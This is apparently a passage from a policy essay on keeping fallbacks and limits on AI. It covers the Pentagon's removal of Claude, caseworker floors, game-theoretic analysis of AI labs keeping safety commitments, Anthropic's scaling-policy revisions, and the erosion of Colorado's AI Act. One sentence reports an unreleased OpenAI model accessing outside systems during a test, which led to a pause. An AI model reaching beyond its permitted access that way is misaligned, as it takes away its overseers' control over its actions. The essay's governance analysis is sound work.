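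The six months reflected the expected difficulty of replacing Claude. Before the ban, an official conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because rival models were behind in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Another predicted "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

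A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) explains why removing Anthropic's Claude was slow. Maven, the software company Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and supporting targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. One contractor's chief executive thought that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff stalled because they preferred Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle. Some people went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

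Contractors had trouble even finding where their software used Claude. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its suppliers to report every use of Anthropic's products, but software companies buy from one another, so a user may not know which model an application depends on. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. A March memo had allowed exemptions beyond the deadline only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

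The Pentagon did remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the classified transition was about 90% complete on 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an October television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Both men had reasons to play down the difficulty, since Michael was defending the ban and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models. But even if their accounts are off by a few months, Abiri's phrase "too deeply integrated" looks too strong, because Claude was only too embedded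 to remove quickly, in the middle of a war, without a plan.

The parties disagree about who put the military in this position. Hegseth said American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Michael told CBS News that the company had to trust the military at some level, because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and internal policies restricted autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that crossing the company's red lines would be contrary to American values. Anthropic also said the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would have let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will. On either account, the Pentagon came to depend on a supplier before settling how it could use the product.

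The case is weaker evidence about returning work to people, because the Pentagon mostly replaced one company's models with those of others. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. A military that had reassigned the other 49 planners could change models in a few months and still be unable to plan on that scale without any model. CBS News points out that the war could still be fought without AI. The weapons can be used without it, but it's less clear that the military could fight at the same pace.

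### What a fallback costs

For the benefits agency, the most reliable remedy is a minimum number of caseworkers. The earlier draft set this floor at 240, but that would leave a backlog of 120,000 claims if renewal were refused, so the floor has to be 267. Software could then never decide more than a third of the claims. After eight years the agency would employ 158 more caseworkers than it would have without the floor. If each costs $80,000 a year, the agency gives up about $12.6 million a year in savings. These caseworkers would be deciding claims, so the money isn't wasted, but a finance ministry will see that software could do their work for less.

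A cheaper version would pay former caseworkers to come back for two weeks a year, as military reservists do. Two weeks' pay for 158 people comes to about $490,000. But they might take the money and then stay in their new jobs when the agency needs them.

Regular drills would test both arrangements. Suppose the agency has ten offices of equal size, and after four years a randomly chosen one works for a month without the software. It has about 1,670 claims to decide, of which the software would have taken 800. Deciding those 800 would occupy 19 extra caseworkers for the month, at a staff cost of about $127,000. The office shouldn't be able to borrow the best caseworkers from the other nine, because those offices would have none to spare in a real shutdown. The auditor can run the software in the background and have someone check the cases where it disagrees with the caseworker before any letter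 goes out. This protects claimants and measures how much skill the staff have lost.

An agency that fails such a drill should have to stop any further automation and hire staff until it passes. The earlier reversibility rule allowed an agency to go on automating a task only if it had passed the drill. Failure would therefore force the agency to switch the software off just after showing that it can't cope without it, and an auditor who foresaw the backlog would be tempted to pass the agency anyway.

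Exportable records are cheaper. The agency should own a readable copy of every claim file, and the Maven case suggests that it also needs the prompts, workflows and decision rules that staff and contractors build around a model. The contract should require a list of every system that depends on the supplier, including through subcontractors. To test the records, the auditor could give caseworkers 200 exported files each year and see whether they can decide the claims from those files alone. Suppliers will charge for this, and some will object that their workflows are trade secrets. The agency can settle that dispute more easily before it signs the contract than after it has let half its caseworkers go.

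Exit terms should require the supplier to keep the service running at the old price until a replacement is ready, which for the agency means 18 months if caseworkers are to take over. The terms have to apply whether the supplier or the agency ends the contract, and this commitment will raise the bids. The agency could also buy from two suppliers. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and having several does make it easier to drop one. But a second supplier doesn't keep caseworkers employed, and it may make a return to human decisions less likely, because the agency can answer complaints about one system by switching to the other.

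Some faults can't wait 18 months, so the agency needs a way to stop the software at once. The statute should limit the time between the order to halt and the software's last decision, for example to one minute, because an auditor can measure it. AI companies sometimes have to halt their own work too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

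Stopping a training run mostly loses a company time and money, whereas stopping the benefits software leaves people without an income. The agency's halt procedure therefore has to cover claims in progress. The agency could freeze all refusals, continue existing payments and pay new claimants provisionally until a caseworker reaches their file. Since the agency normally refuses one claim in ten, a backlog of 100,000 would include about 10,000 people who were not entitled to the money, and the state would recover only some of what it paid them. But claimants who are receiving payments can wait much longer for a decision, so legislators could refuse renewal even after a longer interval.

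## Keeping a limit when competitors do not

A benefits agency with a good fallback can manage without its software, but its government may still be reluctant to switch it off if neighbouring countries keep theirs running. Caseworkers cost money, and a country that does without them can offer employers lower taxes. Similarly, an AI company that spends three months testing a new model may lose customers and researchers to a rival that spends two weeks. How much a country or company loses by keeping a limit depends on whether its competitors keep one too.

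### A game with two companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have the same limit, such as a waiting period before they use a new model to help build the next one. Each can keep the limit or drop it. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer keeping the limit together, which gives each a payoff of 3, to both dropping it, which gives each 1. But each gains 1 by dropping the limit whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

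A promise by one side doesn't help. If A announces that it will keep the limit whatever B does, B still gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. B therefore drops it, and A gets 0, the worst result in the table.

A fine can remove the incentive to drop the limit. If an inspector has probability *p* of catching a company that drops the limit and fining it *F*, the company loses *pF* on average by dropping it. The gain is always 1, so keeping the limit is at least as good whenever *pF* is at least 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to be at least 2. With a 10% chance, it has to be at least 10, which the company might be unable to pay, since no company in this game earns more than 4. In that case, improving inspection is more useful than raising the fine.

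A reward for restraint would work as well as a penalty if it were also worth at least 1. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, relies on something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, but recruits seem unlikely to make up for a lost lead in the most capable models. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

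### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Companies face this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other for dropping the limit. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to keep a limit as long as named others keep it too. It carries a threat to drop the limit if they do, which is believable because once B has dropped it, A gets 1 by following and 0 by keeping it. A company that promises unconditionally gives up this threat.

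Whether the threat works depends on how long a company can cheat before the other responds. Let each company value next month's payoff at *d* times this month's, and let *L* be the number of months from the start of a breach to the response. A company that cheats gets 4 a month for *L* months and 1 a month after that. With later months discounted, this is worth the same as a steady monthly payoff of

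4(1 − d^L) + d^L = 4 − 3d^L

Keeping the limit is worth 3 a month, so the companies keep it if d^L is at least 1/3, where L is the lag in months. At d = 0.9, they can tolerate a lag of up to ten months, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 is about 0.31. At d = 0.8, they can tolerate at most four months.

A company also cares less about the future if the rivalry may not last. If an outside event has a one-in-ten chance of ending it each month, a *d* of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the tolerable lag falls to five months. The lag includes the time A needs to notice a breach, become sure enough to act, and restart the work it had stopped, which may mean getting back computing capacity it has rented to someone else.

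The calculation assumes that A can still hurt B by responding, which isn't true if a short lead decides the race. Suppose a company that gets three months ahead wins for good, taking 4 a month for ever while the other gets nothing. If A needs four months to respond, B gains by cheating however patient it is, because 4 a month for ever always beats 3. Each company knows that the other is in this position, which gives it a reason to cheat first. AI systems that help build their own successors could make short leads decisive by letting the leader pull further ahead every month. In that case, a ten-month lag in responding would be far too long, and even a few weeks might be too long.

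Responding quickly also raises the risk of error, because the evidence will be weaker. If there is a 5% chance each month that one company wrongly concludes that the other has cheated and drops the limit for good, the arrangement has a 54% chance of lasting a year (0.95^12). A temporary response, which ends when the other company is back in compliance, deters cheating less but does less damage when it is a mistake.

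### Punishing only those who promised

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a more detailed race. Two teams compete for a large prize that takes about 100 development steps to reach. Taking precautions reduces a team's payoff and holds it to speed 1. A team that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies that have done best.

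In this model, two teams can both gain by skipping precautions if the risk of disaster is low enough. At speed 1.5, teams that both skip them reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if they avoid a disaster. Both come out ahead if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which means a risk below a third. When the risk is above about 78%, teams take precautions without any rule. Between those figures, they face a dilemma like the one in the table, because they would do better if both took precautions but tend to skip them.

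Punishing every team that skips precautions can help when the risk is in the middle range, but it also discourages the low-risk racing that benefits both teams. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to commit to precautions, and punish only those that commit and then skip them. A team that refuses to commit goes unpunished, but committed teams skip precautions against it too, so it can't exploit their restraint. Under this arrangement, teams mostly raced when the risk was low and took precautions more often in the middle range. It worked whether a rival or an outside institution did the punishing. Where punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some teams committed and then cheated.

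The model provides decent support for conditional commitments backed by sanctions, and counts against promises without them. The case for letting companies opt out is much weaker, because a disaster in the model harms only the team that caused it. Racing at a 30% risk of disaster therefore counts as good for everyone, since the total excludes people outside the race. The punishment in the main examples is also severe, cutting an offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Few AI companies could slow a rival that much, although Han and colleagues suggest damaging its reputation as one method.

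### Anthropic promises to pause

Anthropic tried something close to a unilateral promise in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

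Anthropic's policy had an *escape clause*, a term that lets a party drop its commitment in stated circumstances. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in which AI could help with the defence, such as a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, in October 2024, made the condition much easier to meet. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest in making the case to the US government for regulation.

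The wider clause made the promise conditional on ordinary competition, and it could release Anthropic before a rival had crossed any line. In the two-company game, a conditional promise is more sensible than an unconditional one. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that Anthropic would pause regardless.

Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements. Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy's version history that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the revised policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that rushing made the tests worse, and that it thought insiders made little difference to the threats in question. Both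 explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic was setting the requirements it had to meet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the pause commitment. It divides the old requirements into plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The main reason, as in the game, is that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment before it had been forced to pause.

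Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had done less than it hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible without collective action. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

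The evidence that a model has crossed a threshold can be ambiguous. This should worry anyone who drafts a trigger, because it would be a problem even if every competitor had accepted the limit. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very costly safeguards or a pause. An outside body could make the declaration instead, but it would face the same evidence.

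Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to the original promise, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. Anthropic says the policy also led it to build better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. So a unilateral promise can spread when it is fairly easy to keep. The 2026 rewrite kept the safeguards that the company could build at reasonable cost but dropped the commitment to stop.

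### Whether Anthropic had tied itself to the mast

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the policy had been easy to see as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that early advice on writing them had suggested escape clauses. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company to the mast. Others complained that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

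Karnofsky has a good case based on the policy's text, since anyone could read the escape clause and the company could always rewrite the policy. The critics have a stronger case about what Anthropic led people to expect. Williams and Freund also think the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. This matters for future promises because a conditional commitment can't influence others if they don't believe the company making it.

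Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but they came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was best. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They also liked two additions, a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally.

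Their argument that honesty is better than an empty promise is persuasive, but the old promise wasn't completely empty. As they point out, breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway will attract less. The new documents also rely largely on Anthropic's own judgement. Williams and Freund suggest commitments the company could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Both would have been easier to keep under competition than a pause, because they cost much less.

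Karnofsky also argued that the current situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose joint restraint is worth only 1 to a trailing company, because it would be stuck in second place, while a race is worth 2 and dropping the limit while others hold back is worth 4. The threat of a race won't deter this company, because it prefers a race to joint restraint. To keep it from dropping the limit while others hold back, the expected penalty has to be 3, the difference between 4 and 1. If any serious competitor is in this position, promises between companies won't be enough, and someone with the power to impose a penalty has to step in.

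### Conditional commitments in the current policy

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains two conditional commitments under which the company would delay its own work. The first applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their overall reduction of risk.

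Neither commitment covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second may not apply even if every competitor is careful, because Anthropic may lack strong evidence about some of them. If it has three serious competitors and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have that evidence about all three only about half the time (0.8^3).

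Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if competitors fell short, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do well or Anthropic is clearly ahead. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, the strong safeguards stay in force under the old policy but never take effect under the new one. This will often be the case, because companies guard their secrets.

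Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. The first revision clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought fit. Another let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The July revision changed the test for "highly capable", on which both conditional commitments depend. In February, a model met the test if it could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Now, if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady, the test is met only if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

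Anthropic explained that the test was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had been hard to define. That may well be true, but changing the test changes what the company has promised. The board can approve such a change after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish it until the day it takes effect, so competitors who relied on the old wording might get no warning. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

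### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development on condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted a credible way for them to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that the call was genuine. A company risks little by making an offer with such demanding conditions, since nobody is likely to take it up soon. But a sincere company in the two-company game would make the same offer, so the conditions alone can't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

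A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter binds nobody and is useful mainly as information. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In the game, a company that knows its rival prefers joint restraint to a race has more reason to offer a conditional commitment. But the signatories were employees, and their companies may have different preferences.

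*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. It proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

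The second essay, on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. This answers Williams and Freund, who had complained that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. As a first step of its own, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

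Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days each time, or 360 to 540 days in total. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can continue the research during each wait. Still, 14 days is long enough to test whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers, and Anthropic described the wait as an experiment.

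Reports differ about a second measure. Parekh describes a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training Anthropic's next model, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a training delay. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company that only postpones release can still use the model to build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped, so investors didn't seem to mind either way. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short unilateral delay hurts a company far less than the zero payoff in the game implies.

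The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four tentative options for American law. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

The second option would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside users and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. With limited exceptions, companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety portion. This rule gets around the difficulty of defining safety research, because a company that passed off ordinary development as safety research would be giving it away to competitors.

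Under the third option, companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research, about 20 times Anthropic's wait. The fourth would cap the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this ideal if done well, but the hardest to carry out. Their example cap of 1% existential risk per month adds up to about 11% a year, so the number would need at least as much debate as the method.

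All four options would be law, so a company couldn't opt out, although it could lobby for delays and exemptions. The law would not bind foreign competitors. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible as long as those companies depend on American work, but slowing American progress would not hold back a company that can advance by itself.

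Governments have so far produced voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments by AI companies signed on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check. Companies can also usually replace the auditors they hire. Auditors could eventually detect a breach of a joint limit, but these deadlines don't require any company to slow down.

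Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help a little by letting competitors learn of a problem sooner. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep every promise and still learn nothing about two of their main rivals.

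### How states leave an arms-control treaty

When Anthropic suggested a pause in June, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The main one was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country sent inspectors to the other's sites until 2001.

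The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing side had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. This is stricter than anything in the AI agreements, because the other side gets a warning and a reason it can dispute. But the withdrawing country still judges for itself whether its reason is good enough.

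In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles. The notice period gave diplomats time to talk, but it didn't preserve the limit, because the United States and Russia both suspended their obligations when it began.

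Almost five years passed between the accusation and the American response. That delay was tolerable because missile programmes move slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the formula allows a lag of ten years. AI companies release several generations of models in five years, so a commitment with the treaty's exit terms would need much faster inspection.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | To what | Who verifies | How one leaves |
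|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | It only asks the US government for help | Nobody | There is nothing to leave |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Embedded evaluators could | Anthropic can end the experiment |
| Nine-month rule (Lifland and colleagues) | US companies, if Congress enacts it | Using only older models for AI research | Auditors | Congress has to change the law |
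| White House Accord | Companies, voluntarily | Safety teams and outside auditors | Auditors whom the companies hire | A company can stop complying |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Some outside testing and shared alerts | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | A signatory can stop complying |
| Missile treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | No ground-launched missiles in the banned range | Each other's inspectors, until 2001 | Six months' notice with reasons |

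### A conditional commitment for AI companies

The leading companies could combine a waiting period with the treaty's notice rule and much quicker inspection.

1. Each member waits 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. An independent inspector decides which models count.
2. The members pay the inspector jointly, and no member can dismiss the inspector alone. The inspector reads every member's usage logs each month and publishes the findings within 30 days. Missing logs count as a breach.
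3. Each member pays a deposit in advance and loses it if the inspector finds a breach.
4. While a breach lasts, the other members may shorten their own wait to match the offender's. The full wait returns once the inspector reports that the breach is over.
5. If the inspector finds that a company outside the agreement has caught up, members may shorten their wait to match that company's, but no further.
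6. A member may leave after six months' notice and must publish its reasons. The limit binds it until the notice runs out, and it forfeits the deposit if it stops earlier.

A breach that begins just after a monthly check would be found within about two months. If the inspector catches four breaches in five, the deposit must be at least 1.25 in the game's units, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The fifth term is a narrower escape clause than Anthropic's 2024 clause. If an outsider waits only 30 days, members must still wait 30 days. A clause that released them completely would let one careless company abolish the limit for everyone.

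The members would probably need an antitrust exemption, since they would be agreeing to compete less. A two-month lag is still too long if a six-week lead is decisive. In that case, the inspector would have to control access to each new model during the wait, so that a company couldn't use it early and accept the penalty later.

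## How limits wear away under economic pressure at home

A limit can lose its force even without foreign competition, because it always burdens someone at home. A finance ministry has to pay for caseworkers, a software company loses a contract, and an employer has to explain decisions it used to make freely. Repeal would require an open vote that these groups might lose, and they often have easier ways to get what they want.

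### Five ways to weaken a limit without repealing it

Suppose the benefits agency's law says that only a caseworker may refuse a claim, and the finance ministry wants to spend less on caseworkers.

| Form of erosion | What happens at the agency | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | The rule starts a year late | Something the rule depends on, such as an audit standard, is behind schedule |
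| Exemption | The rule stops covering housing claims because another law already regulates them | A department or industry asks the legislature to treat it as already compliant |
| Redefinition | "Refusing" no longer includes closing a claim as incomplete | Reported compliance improves while staff and software do the same work as before |
| Non-enforcement | The auditor stops checking | Complaints rise but cases don't, or the inspection budget shrinks |
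| Override | The national government forbids regional limits on software | Companies stop lobbying the legislature that made the rule and turn to the courts or the government above it |

The effects of small changes like these multiply. If an exemption removes a fifth of the agency's 20,000 yearly refusals, a new definition removes a quarter of the rest, and inspectors check only half of what remains, the rule has real force in 6,000 cases (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3). The rule has then lost 70% of its reach, although no legislator voted for a cut of that size. The auditor could make the loss visible by publishing the share of refusals that a caseworker verifiably decided each year, using the definitions that applied when the rule began.

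Some of these changes will be sensible. A second law may make the first redundant, or a definition may cover things nobody meant to restrict. So the early signs justify a closer look at a change but don't show that it is bad.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went through all five forms in two years without taking effect. It would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning software unlawfully treating groups of people differently. It was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

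Governor Jared Polis put Colorado's AI Act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the session was mainly meant to close a $750 million budget gap, and that technology companies had complained the law was too strict and would hold back innovation. According to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, Polis thought the law could cost the state up to $6 million a year. That is less than 1% of the gap, so the budget was a weak reason to take up AI in that session. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* reports four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Legislators could not agree on a rewrite and delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

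In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to LawFuel, a magistrate judge granted a joint motion to freeze enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. Before the court ruled on the challenge, the legislature passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

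The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires companies to tell people when software "materially influences" an important decision about them, such as a loan, a job or a public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for corrections and a human review.

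The act defines that review well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This is stricter than California's No Robo Bosses Act, which lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data. But a company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". As software gets cheaper, paying a person to review its decisions will look less reasonable, so a company could argue for fewer reviews every year without any change in the law.

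Other parts of the act narrow its scope. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing state law on algorithms, and exempts most health-care organizations from most of its duties. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, draft or route information for human review. Niu's history of the palace eunuchs gives drafters reason to worry about such tools.

Enforcement looks limited, because only the attorney general can enforce the act and legislators gave the department just $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time employee extra for the first financial year. At 1,800 hours a year for a full-time job, the extra staff time comes to 720 hours, enough for about seven 100-hour investigations. The department can also use its existing staff, but the budget suggests that legislators didn't expect many cases. Until 2030, a company that breaks the rules by mistake normally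 gets 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue.

Every January from 2028, the attorney general must also report how many cases the department has brought and how many companies used the 60 days. These reports would be a good way to spot non-enforcement, but the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day period, and that subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Unless the legislature amends the act, it will get only two reports. This sunset looks accidental, like that of the review requirement described earlier.

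The act was still due to start on 1 January 2027 when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reviewed it on 20 November. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, had already asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. The request was predictable because the statute lets the attorney general finish the rules as late as the day it takes effect. Weiser's department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw fairly objects that this promise is vague and doesn't bind the department. The promise is also bad for the public, who can't tell which parts of the law the state means to enforce.

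The same comments object to a draft rule that would presume software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That's true, but a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined the evidence independently. The benefits agency could do so easily if its caseworkers recorded their conclusions before seeing the software's. Without the presumption, someone who had lost a job would have to prove what a manager was thinking. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage, so the limit has organized defenders.

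### The European Union moves its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Apart from its bans, its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets public benefits. Among other things, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices a year later.

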